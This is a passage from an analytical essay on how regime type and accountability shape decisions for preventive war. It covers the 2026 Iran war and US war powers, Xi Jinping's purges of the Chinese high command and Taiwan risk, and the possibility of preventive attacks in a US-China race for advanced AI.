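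In September, Thom Tillis of North Carolina became the latest Republican senator to switch to supporting the Iran war powers measure, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026). His vote brought Republican support to four of the party's 53 senators, after nearly seven months of an unpopular war.

### Why a majority was not enough

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 was supposed to let Congress end a war by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision cast doubt on whether such a resolution is binding. A joint resolution is binding, but the president can veto it, and Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone votes, 34 senators are enough to keep a war going. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*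 (2026) points out that this inverts the Constitution's requirement that the president win a majority in Congress to start a war.

The 1973 law also requires the president to withdraw forces after 60 days if Congress has not authorised the fighting. On 1 May, the day of the deadline, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with the April ceasefire, so the limit no longer applied. Just Security's lawyers reply that a blockade is an act of war, that the navy had disabled and seized an Iranian ship on 19 April, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff counted more than ten Iranian attacks on American forces since the ceasefire. Trump also told an audience on 1 May, "We're in a war."

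Earlier presidents had also found ways around the 60-day limit. Ronald Reagan reported a series of clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, and Barack Obama's administration argued in 2011 that bombing Libya did not amount to hostilities. But this dispute matters less to the question of who can start a preventive war than how many days the limit allows. The heaviest fighting lasted 38 days, from 28 February to 7 April. A president who strictly obeyed the limit could have fought that whole phase, killed Iran's leader and stopped three weeks before the deadline.

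A minority has more leverage over funding, because 41 senators can block a bill to pay for the war. The administration floated a request for $200 billion and then quietly dropped it, which may show that the threat of a blocked bill worked. That threat did not prevent the strikes in July, presumably because the Pentagon could draw for some time on money it already had.

### Saunders on advisers

Saunders expected that neither Congress nor the public would restrain the president. In *The Insiders' Game*, she argues that the people most able to restrain a president are the officials around him. Advisers who have their own reputations and friends in Congress can damage a president by criticising a plan in public. They can also pass information to legislators, who can hold up the rest of the president's programme. A president who expects this may drop the plan or offer the advisers a concession.

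The cost of overruling them is part of k, but unlike punishment by voters, it comes before the war, when the president can still change course, and it depends on a handful of people whom the president appointed. Saunders's example of a concession is Bush's decision to seek United Nations approval before invading Iraq. He did so largely to keep the public support of his secretary of state, Colin Powell, and the war still went ahead.

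Her example of advisers preventing an attack is from 2018, when the first Trump administration was reportedly considering a limited "bloody nose" strike on North Korea. The defence secretary, James Mattis, and other Pentagon officials resisted, and Victor Cha, Trump's choice for ambassador to South Korea, opposed the idea publicly. Cha lost the nomination, but the administration shelved the strike.

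By 2026 Trump had filled his administration with loyalists. Saunders saw no adviser whose caution he would heed, and thought the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, were unlikely to resist him. She concluded that Trump "can decide to go to war the way a personalist ruler can." The attack came within the week. Vice President JD Vance did not hide his opposition, but he supported the war once Trump had decided on it. If Vance hopes to run for president in 2028, he may have had more to lose by breaking with Trump than Trump had by ignoring him.

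The argument was published before the war, which counts in its favour. It also compares the same president, under the same constitution, in two situations with different advisers, which removes much of the usual difficulty in comparing regimes. But the targets also differed. North Korea had nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul, while Iran had no bomb and had recently lost part of its nuclear programme to American strikes. Cautious officials would have had better arguments against attacking North Korea, and even a president surrounded by loyalists might have decided against it. Trump's decision in 2026 is therefore consistent with Saunders's theory but does not show that advisers like Mattis would have stopped him.

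Comparing Trump with a personalist ruler is useful for understanding the decision to go to war, but not what followed it. Saddam Hussein's colleagues could not safely tell him he was wrong about Kuwait, and no election followed. American officials who opposed the war risked their careers, but legislators, newspapers and voters attacked it freely. The two cases are similar because nobody had both the power and the will to stop the order. Saunders's theory also implies that the presence of such a person can vary from one administration to the next, even when the rules that define a democracy stay the same.

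### Punishment after the war began

The war did hurt Trump politically. By early June his approval rating had fallen more than three points since the war began, to 40 per cent, and a quarter of his 2024 voters opposed the war. The Democrats' lead in polls for Congress reached 6.8 points at the end of May, a swing of more than nine points since 2024. Brookings expected this to help them in the November 2026 midterm elections.

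It is difficult to say how much of that was due to the war. Trump's approval had been falling for most of his second term, and a president's party usually loses seats at the midterms. A poor Republican result could not by itself show that voters were punishing the decision to attack Iran, because the war had also raised fuel prices, and voters can dislike high prices without having a view on preventive war. The votes of individual legislators provide a little more evidence. Susan Collins of Maine, who faced a difficult re-election, began to vote against the war in the spring. She may have had reasons other than her re-election, and most Republicans continued to support the war.

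A penalty can prevent a war only if the leader expects it. In the worked example, the leader attacks if the expected penalty, k, is below 0.1. Suppose the penalty would be 0.4 for a long war and zero for a quick victory. A leader who puts the chance of a long war at 20 per cent estimates k at 0.08 and attacks. If the chance is really 50 per cent, k is 0.2 and the leader should not have attacked. Voters would punish a long war just as severely in either case, but too late to prevent it. Trump's experience in Venezuela may well have made him too confident of a short war, and since he cannot run for a third term, voters could punish him only through his party.

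Punishment might still have restrained Trump from fighting on. The April ceasefire and the June memorandum fit that idea, but the July escalation does not. It came after both houses had voted against the war, when he was already unpopular and the midterms were less than four months away. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported new talks on 9 November, after the election, when electoral pressure should have been easing. Punishment may have affected the scale of the fighting more than whether it continued. On 3 December Trump boasted that the blockade was working "without even using major force", according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. A blockade is easier to defend to voters than a bombing campaign, though he may simply have thought it more effective.

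### Whether Iran was too weak to count

Schweller's rule allows democracies to attack weak opponents, so a defender of the rule can accept everything above and say that the war with Iran does not break it. This is a fair reply for the United States, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and the American air force could bomb it for weeks at a time. Eighteen American service members had died by late July, whereas a war against a great power would have killed thousands in days. The reply is weaker for Israel, because Iran has about nine times as many people, although Israel had the stronger air force and American help.

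Iran was able to do more harm than its military weakness suggested. According to American intelligence reports in the spring, it still had about 70 per cent of its missiles and had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Iran should still count as a weak opponent under Schweller's rule, even though the war went badly, because the rule is about the choice leaders face beforehand. In February 2026 Trump had good reason to think that American losses would be small.

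The war therefore does not refute the rule, but it raises a problem for the explanation behind it, which is that citizens tolerate wars that demand little of them. Americans did tolerate the invasion of Iraq at first, but within days of the attack on Iran more of them opposed the war than supported it, and Trump had neither asked for their consent nor needed it. Public opinion did not constrain the president's decision, and it is not obvious that it would constrain a president more against a stronger enemy.

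A stronger enemy would still change the calculation in other ways. The president and his generals would expect heavier losses, and more legislators might object. In March, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, voted against limiting the war because it was being fought from the air, but said that sending ground troops would require the approval of Congress. Senators who apply that test would resist an invasion but let a president begin a very large war with missiles and aircraft.

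## How free Xi Jinping is to start a war

Saunders thought Trump, with only loyalists around him, could decide on war the way a personalist ruler can. Xi Jinping, who has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, faces no competitive election and no legislature that would vote against him. Weeks generally classifies China after 1976 as a machine, a regime in which party insiders can remove the leader. On that view, Xi should be about as wary of war as an elected president. But that classification depends on habits of collective leadership that Xi has largely abandoned.

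### From collective leadership to one man

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors tried to prevent another Mao. Deng Xiaoping, the dominant leader of the 1980s, warned that "over-concentration of power is liable to give rise to arbitrary rule by individuals". Jiang Zemin gave up his posts between 2002 and 2004, and Hu Jintao gave up his in 2012 and 2013. Most observers expected Xi to leave after ten years too.

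*Is Xi Jinping now a 'leader for life,' like Mao?* (Wallace 2018) describes how Xi escaped these limits. He packed senior posts with supporters, bypassed rival offices through small committees he controlled, and then changed the rules. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms. At the 2022 party congress, Xi filled the other six seats on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body, with his confidants. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-off in Xi Jinping's Selection of Party Top Brass*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, concluded that the leadership no longer had any internal checks.

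In 2018, Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright used an eight-component index of personalism to assess Xi's power in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?*. Most of the components concern how power is divided between the leader and either the ruling party or the security forces. The researchers judged that Xi had not yet become a personalist dictator but was moving closer. High office already depended on loyalty to him, and he largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus. But he had no paramilitary force loyal to him alone, as Vladimir Putin has in Russia's National Guard, and he had risen through a party that he did not create. They note that such parties are better at resisting a leader's attempts to control them.

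V-Dem also measures how far a government portrays its leader as having extraordinary gifts. *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping* (Jadeja 2022) shows that China's score was very high under Mao, fell a long way, and was near Mao's level again by 2017. This is weaker evidence about the political risk of starting a war, because a leader with a personality cult can still have colleagues who are able to remove him.

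The old rules may never have been very firm. *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (2021) argues that Xi's rise to personal dominance cannot be explained if the party had institutionalised its elite politics. If that is right, Jiang and Hu were constrained by the strength of their rivals, and Xi escaped that constraint by defeating his own.

### The purge of the high command

The clearest change since 2018 is in the military leadership. In October 2022, the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, consisted of Xi and six officers. Xi has since removed five of the six.

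| Officer | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Came under investigation in January 2026, expelled in September |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman, and a former commander of the forces facing Taiwan | Purged in 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister in 2023 | Received a suspended death sentence in May 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work, which manages promotions | Dismissed in 2024 |
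| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Came under investigation in January 2026, expelled in September |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of the military's anti-corruption body | Became vice-chairman in 2025 |

Zhang Youxia mattered most, because many people regarded him as Xi's closest ally in the military. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reports that the party accused him and Liu of taking very large sums, forming factions and being disloyal. China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that the Politburo, the party's leading body of about two dozen people, approved the expulsions on 21 September after considering reports from the Central Military Commission. By then the commission consisted of Xi and Zhang Shengmin. Two days later the army's newspaper wrote that the expulsions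 had removed "a major hidden political danger", according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). That suggests the leadership saw the two men as a threat to its control of the army, although an official editorial is poor evidence of what the men did.

Rebuilding has been slow. In July Xi promoted two officers to full general. By August newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts (CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026)). At its annual meeting in late October, the party's Central Committee removed 34 of its few hundred members. Sixteen of the 34 were military officers, going by the names in Sing Tao Daily's *中共五中全會閉幕* (2026). The committee also put Zhang Shengmin on the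 Politburo, but he and Xi remained the only members of the commission (ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026)).

Xi looks much like a personalist dictator on appointments, loyalty and control of the armed forces. But he has no private army, and he still runs the country through a party with its own procedures. China is probably best described as a machine regime that has moved most of the way towards what Weeks calls a boss regime, in which nobody can remove the civilian leader.

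### Why a purge might free a leader to fight

In *Double-Edged Swords*, Sudduth (2026) argues that purges of senior officers affect the chance of war in two opposite ways. One is by weakening insiders' power to punish the leader. Chinese leaders normally fall through party deliberations run by civilians, and a coup is much less likely. But civilians who want to remove a leader need to know that senior officers will back them. A purged general can no longer meet potential allies at high-level gatherings or reward subordinates, and his former friends avoid him because they fear being implicated. Chinese leaders seem to understand the danger of links between politicians and soldiers, since civilian officials with extensive military ties are significantly less likely to reach the highest party bodies.

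Sudduth reports that, across countries, a successful attempt to remove a leader is almost 13 per cent less likely if he has purged the military in the previous three years. In the worked example, the leader values office at 0.5 and loses the war with probability 0.3, so he attacks if the chance that a defeat would cost him his office is below two-thirds. If a purge reduced that chance by the same 13 per cent, it could fall from 75 to 65 per cent, and he would then attack. But the effect is modest, and it would change his decision only if the chance had been between about 67 and 77 per cent before the purge.

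The finding may also overstate how much purges protect leaders. Sudduth points out that leaders tend to purge top officers only when the military is too disorganised to mount a successful coup, so some of the leaders who survived after a purge were already safe. In Xi's case, it may matter more that he removed his most powerful general and nobody retaliated, which shows other insiders that resistance is unlikely to work.

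Wallace mentions that Xi broke an understanding that retired leaders were safe from prosecution, so he could be prosecuted himself if he lost power. His chance of removal may have fallen, but removal would now be worse for him, which gives him more reason to avoid a war he might lose. In the worked example, a leader with an even chance of surviving defeat attacked. If losing office might also mean prison, and he values keeping it at 0.8 instead of 0.5, k rises from 0.075 to 0.12 and he does not attack.

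### Why the same purge might hold him back

Sudduth also describes how purges weaken the army. They remove capable officers, promote loyal ones, and break up the working relationships that complicated operations depend on. An invasion of Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, would be one of the most complicated operations an army could attempt. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were the only members of the commission with combat experience. In the worked example, a fall in the chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.65 made an attack pointless even for a leader with no domestic worries, so a small loss of military skill can cancel a large gain in a leader's political freedom to start a war.

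Sudduth infers that a leader who expects to fight soon will avoid such purges. Saddam Hussein, for example, began promoting officers on merit once he realised he might lose his war with Iran, and his army performed much better in 1987 and 1988. Chinese leaders also promoted more officers with combat experience when they felt threatened from abroad, such as after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. On this reasoning, the removal of Zhang and Liu is evidence that Xi was not planning a war for 2026 or 2027.

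Another possible reading, held by some analysts, is that Xi dismissed Zhang because the two disagreed about when the army should be ready. *Where There Is No Will, There Is No Way* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, describes this view, in which Zhang preferred a deadline of 2035 to the official target of 2027. If that is true, Xi removed the man best placed to tell him to wait. Nobody outside the leadership can check it, and the published charges do not help much.

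Damage to the army restrains Xi only if he knows about it, and the purge makes it less likely that he will. Officers who want to keep their jobs have a reason to tell him what he wants to hear. Swanström, Chen and Descamps (2026), in *The Zhang Youxia Purge and Taiwan's Security*, think this makes the present period more dangerous. At the start of 2023 at least 30 high-ranking generals headed key departments and commands, and by February 2026 only seven did. The purge was especially hard on officers who had spent decades planning operations against Taiwan. Their replacements know less about the difficulties of such operations and can show loyalty by proposing bold plans, while a commander who dwells on logistics may look disloyal. AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026) reported that senior officers spent ten weeks earlier this year on a political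 course that required them to confess their failings.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on Xi believing what he hears. A leader who has just expelled his top generals for dishonesty has good reason to distrust optimistic reports from the men who replaced them. He might heavily discount those reports, or he might think the purge has solved the problem. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by AsiaOne, believes that Xi accepts lower readiness for now because he expects a more disciplined and capable army later. If so, Xi knows about at least some of the damage and has a reason to wait until he has repaired it.

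### When the risk might be highest

Joel Wuthnow, a specialist on the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, argues in *The Danger in the Middle* (2026) that the risk of war is low for a year or two, highest from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, and lower again under Xi's successor.

In the near term, the purges may limit Xi's ability to start a war by disrupting the military's command. The Pentagon counted 43 generals and admirals purged since July 2023, 29 of them senior operational commanders. The 2012 to 2015 campaign mostly hit logistics officers and political commissars, who supervise loyalty. Replacing the commanders takes time because the purge also reached the offices that vet candidates. Wuthnow thinks China could still rehearse attacks around Taiwan or even impose a limited quarantine, but that a full-scale war would have had no functioning high command to lead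 it. Events since February have been consistent with this so far. The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027 (Loo, 2026, *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*), and a full commission is unlikely to be in place before then.

In the middle period, Xi should have better commanders who are less able to contradict him. Wuthnow's example is Yang Zhibin, who took over the command facing Taiwan in December 2025 after serving as deputy commander in three regional commands. Officers like Yang have more experience of combining land, sea and air forces than the men they replace, but they owe their positions to Xi, who as chairman now makes decisions that earlier chairmen left to the generals. Xi will also be in his late seventies by the early 2030s, and Wuthnow thinks ageing autocrats take more risks to secure their legacy.

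A successor would probably be a civilian with few friends in the army. Wuthnow expects corruption and concealment to return, because Xi has relied on the military to investigate itself rather than bringing in outside agents as Stalin did. By the time a successor takes over, China will also have an older population and rivals with better weapons. The forecast is least certain about this period. A new leader might be cautious because he is weak, but he might also want a victory to establish himself. A purge at the start of his rule could repeat the cycle.

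The middle period has some of the logic of preventive war, though Wuthnow does not present it that way. Until his army recovers, Xi gains by waiting, as British leaders thought they did in 1936. Once it has recovered, he may expect the odds to get worse and decide to fight before they do. Such a war would be only partly preventive, since Taiwan would not be the rising power and Xi would be trying to gain territory as well as to avoid a worse position later. Wuthnow advises foreign leaders to tell Xi about the dangers in person, because his own generals may not.

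### China's record of using force

China last fought a war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam, although border fighting continued for a decade. It had earlier fought the United States in Korea from 1950 and India in 1962. ICDS points out that China was badly prepared for both of these earlier wars, sending light infantry against much stronger American forces only months after its own civil war and fighting India just after a catastrophic famine. Being unprepared therefore does not guarantee that China will avoid war. But in both cases, ICDS argues, Mao saw an immediate threat to China's security and thought he had no choice. An attack on Taiwan in response to a declaration of independence would follow that pattern, and it could happen at any point on Wuthnow's timeline.

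China has gone to war without a strongman in power. Mao took it into two of these wars, but in 1979 it fought under a regime that Weeks classifies as a machine. Xi has also been more restrained than his power would suggest. He has pressed China's claims in the South China Sea, around Taiwan and on the Indian border, but Wuthnow notes that he has generally tried to avoid lethal force.

This restraint is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of which type of regime China has become. Suppose a machine in China's position would have a 1 per cent chance of starting a war each year, and a boss a 2 per cent chance. The chance of no war in the eight years since Xi abolished term limits would then be about 92 per cent under a machine and 85 per cent under a boss.

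Some analysts think the danger over Taiwan is falling for reasons that have little to do with the purge. In 2023 the CIA's director reported that Xi had told his army to be ready to invade by 2027, but had not necessarily decided to invade. ICDS expects Xi to wait for Taiwan's 2028 election, because Cheng Li-wun, who leads the opposition Kuomintang, favours closer ties with the mainland. If she won the presidency, Xi might hope to achieve unification without fighting. The forecast could easily be wrong, since only 2.5 per cent of Taiwan's people identify solely as Chinese and Cheng had not yet won her party's nomination when ICDS made it.

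In January, *Xi's Taiwan scorecard* (2026), from the Australian research institute ASPI, weighed seven factors and judged an attack in 2026 unlikely. China's new ships and missiles were the strongest argument for attacking. Doubts about its commanders, possible American and Japanese intervention, and a weak economy counted against it. By some estimates even a limited war would cost China trillions of dollars, and ASPI thinks Xi has generally put the stability of his regime ahead of foreign adventures. Purges do not remove this reason for caution, because a war could badly hurt a party whose legitimacy rests on rising living standards, even if no insider could punish the leader for it.

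The party's institutions also still work to some extent. The October meeting lasted four days, and 162 full members of the Central Committee attended, compared with the 205 who took their seats in 2022. They heard a report from Xi and "unanimously agreed" on the leadership's achievements, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). A committee that only ratifies decisions provides little restraint, but the same kind of committee ratified Khrushchev's removal in 1964, when his protégé Leonid Brezhnev replaced him. Xi's confidants could turn on him after a disastrous war, though they would find it harder to stop him from starting one.

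### What the theories predict

The theories in the earlier sections give quite different answers for a leader in Xi's position.

| Theory | What it assumes about Xi | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Schweller | He is an autocrat, so voters cannot restrain him | Likely to choose preventive war if China declines |
| Weeks, if China is a machine | Party insiders can punish him | About as cautious as an elected leader |
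| Weeks, if China is a boss regime | Nobody can punish him | More ready to use force, even after earlier failures |
| Sudduth | He is freer, but his army is weaker | Depends on which effect he weighs more |
| Wuthnow | His army will recover while he stays dominant | Highest risk from the late 2020s to the early 2030s |
| Lee | Military strategy matters more than regime type | War if he expects a quick victory through surprise |

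In Kim's estimates, a boss has roughly twice the odds of starting a dispute that a machine has, both before and after allowing for rivalries. But most disputes are minor, so this does not mean a boss has twice the odds of launching an invasion.

Lee's theory gives some reason to expect caution whatever Xi's domestic position. Surprise would be difficult because satellites could see China gathering the ships and troops it needed. A failed landing could turn into a long war against the United States as well. A blockade would avoid the landing but would take time to work. Xi would need either great confidence in his forces or a strong reason to think waiting was worse.

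Schweller's prediction depends on that last condition. His theory is about dominant states in decline. For most of Xi's rule, China has been gaining on the United States, which has given it good reasons to be patient. Xi's political freedom would matter much more to the chance of a preventive war if he came to believe that the balance of power was about to shift against China quickly and permanently.

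## Regime type and a preventive attack over advanced AI

Advanced AI could cause a shift of that kind. Many researchers expect companies in the United States or China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Some expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to follow soon after. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that estimates of AGI's arrival have moved much closer, and that many people expect it within a decade while a few maintain that it is already here. If one country reached either one well before the other country, its rival might be unable to catch up. A government that expected to be left behind would have a reason to attack first.

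### When AGI might lead to an attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether AGI might tempt governments to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. After working through three scenarios, they judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and they thought a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely than a war to prevent one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept both conclusions.

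Their framework has four variables, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the available preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems to leaders. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands without attacking, which is the danger in Fearon's commitment problem.

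Regime type is not one of Burdette and Demelash's four variables, though they cite an earlier article by Weeks on how domestic audiences can make an autocrat's threats credible. It could still matter because a country's losses from launching an attack hurt its leader only if somebody can hold the leader to account. It could also affect how inevitable conflict looks. Schweller argues that democracies accommodate one another more readily than they accommodate autocracies. If so, Washington would probably fear a Chinese lead more than an equally large British one.

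The RAND study found that an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A war might therefore depend on what a few people believe about a technology that is still developing. Similarly, in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' beliefs about the size of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but endanger stability. Those who worried most about AI as a threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

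The number of people who decide matters, as well as whether anyone can punish them. Suppose one in five senior officials thinks AGI is worth a war. If one of them decides alone, the chance of choosing war is 20 per cent. If seven decide by majority and form their views independently, it is about 3 per cent. But if three in five hold the view, the committee is more likely to choose war than a single ruler, by 71 per cent to 60. Collective leadership therefore protects against unusual beliefs but not widely shared ones. It also protects less when the members owe their places to the leader, as Xi's colleagues on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee do.

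### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for preventing a race is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project through covert interference or, in the extreme case, attacks on data centres. They expect this threat to deter both superpowers from trying. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

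This is close to Debs and Monteiro's result, in which the threat of a preventive attack deters a rival from arming. That result requires the threatening state to see what its rival is doing and its leader to be willing to carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either condition would hold. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates a safe programme from a dangerous one. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could block an attack.

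Mazarr and two RAND colleagues raised these objections earlier in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). His main worry is that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and might attack because it misread something. He would rather both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their own harder to destroy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

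A promise not to attack also faces the commitment problem, and Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough. Fearon's solution, in which the rising state limits the sources of its new strength, is particularly hard to apply to AI. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Still, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

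Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about what "states" and "superpowers" will not accept, and Mazarr's reply does not consider regime type either. But a threat of sabotage deters only if the other side expects the leader to order it. If Schweller is right, Beijing could discount an American threat to attack Chinese data centres, while Washington would have to take a Chinese threat seriously, and deterrence would restrain only the United States. The recent Iran war, which an American president started without asking Congress, makes this asymmetry look smaller. The asymmetry remains, though, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to reply with.

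### How large the stakes must be

The earlier example used a future prize as large as today's. People who expect AGI to transform the world economy think the future prize is much larger, and a war between great powers would also cost much more. Suppose that F = 6 and that war costs each side 1, as much as today's entire prize. A is behind in AI, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 today to 0.1 if it waits.

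A loses 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 by waiting. For a leader who bears all of cA, the risk of losing today's prize (0.5) and the two sides' costs (1 each) total 2.5, slightly more than the loss from waiting, so he keeps the peace. If a leader bears only half of cA because nobody can make him bear the rest, the total falls to 2.0 and he attacks. Both cases assume no additional political cost k.

| Value of the future prize, F | A's loss from waiting | Leader who feels all of cA | Leader who feels half of cA |
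|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | Keeps the peace | Keeps the peace |
| 6 | 2.4 | Keeps the peace | Attacks |
| 7 | 2.8 | Attacks | Attacks |

With these numbers, accountability changes a leader's decision only if F is between 5 and 6.25. Adding a k of 0.5 for the accountable leader raises the upper limit only to 7.5.

Nobody can measure F before AGI arrives, so the leader's estimate of it is what matters. There are respectable arguments that F is low. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* includes an argument that militaries adapt to each other in ways that would stop even a perfect intelligence from winning easily, so the advantage of being first is smaller than people expect. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New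 American Security (CNAS), that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail to.

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would also keep F low. That was easier to believe a few years ago. They quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a president who meant it literally would put F very high. On the figures above, an elected leader who believes F is 7 would attack, while an unaccountable dictator who believes it is 3 would not, so a difference in beliefs can easily outweigh the difference in regime.

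### Predictions for three situations

The theories covered so far give different answers depending on who is behind and who would attack.

| Theory | China fears an American lead | The United States fears a Chinese lead | The leading state attacks to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweller | China may attack or look for allies | America looks for allies or builds up its own strength | A leading China might attack, and a leading America only if it expected few losses |
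| Weeks, if China is a machine | China is about as cautious as a democracy | America is cautious | Little difference between them |
| Weeks, if China is a boss regime | China is readier to attack | America is cautious | China is readier to attack than America |
| Saunders | No prediction | It depends on the president's advisers | It depends on the advisers, if America leads |
| Lee | China attacks if it expects a quick victory | America attacks if it expects a quick victory | The leader attacks if AI makes a quick victory likely |

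Schweller's predictions apply more directly to the United States than to China, which has never been the dominant power in this rivalry.

### If China fears an American lead

Under most of these theories, Chinese leaders would be the more worrying attackers, but there is little sign yet that they feel the fear that would lead them to attack. According to Mazarr, by most accounts of Chinese official thinking, experts there see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley.

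The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that China has capable spies and that American AI projects probably can't keep their technical progress secret from China. If an American company were close to superintelligence, Chinese intelligence officers would probably know. It is less clear whether they would believe it, because influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that the current kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence.

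Under collective leadership, several senior officials would have to change their minds, but Xi is so dominant that his opinion alone might be enough. Flattering reports could make him slower to notice a real American breakthrough, or let him go on believing in one that never happened. Knowing only that China is close to a boss regime does not tell us which error is more likely.

Chinese forces would find it extremely hard to destroy data centres across the United States, but a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, a short distance from the Chinese coast. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turns into war. Losing the island's factories would hurt China too, but it would hurt the United States more if American companies depended on them more heavily. Xi already has other reasons to want Taiwan, so a war there would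 mix preventive and other motives, as the 1956 Sinai war did, and AI could tip the decision to attack without being the stated reason.

Sudduth's work on purges still applies. In the example, if A's chance of winning today falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss from waiting falls to 1.8 and the risk of losing today's prize rises to 0.6. The leader who feels only half the cost no longer attacks, because his total from attacking is now 2.1, more than the loss from waiting.

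### If the United States fears a Chinese lead

American analysts have begun to discuss attacks openly. In his study for CNAS, Stokes recommends that officials rehearse a decision to halt China's work on AGI, including when and how to do it, and that they prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as suggesting that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also discusses military strikes on data centres, but according to the French site Developpez.com he calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

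Most of Stokes's other recommendations are what Schweller would expect from a declining democracy. They include keeping American technology out of Chinese AI development and offering other countries alternatives to Chinese systems. He lists an attack among the things to rehearse but does not propose carrying one out.

The discussion illustrates Kennan's point about secrecy. Nine days after CNAS published the study, a Chinese news video, 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), reported the idea of a "preventive strike" under a title that attributed it to American anxiety. A public proposal reveals no date or plan, so it harms the United States less than a debate in Congress before an attack would. But it gives China a reason to disperse and protect its data centres years in advance. If officers in Beijing are writing similar studies about American data centres, people outside China are unlikely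 to read them.

Persuading American voters to support a preventive attack on China's AI programme would be harder than it was over Iraq or Iran. Voters already see nuclear programmes as dangerous, but they have no similar association with data centres, which ordinary businesses use. They would have to believe that China was about to build AGI, that AGI would give it a decisive military advantage, and that it would use that advantage against them. A voter who gave each step a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all three at about 22 per cent.

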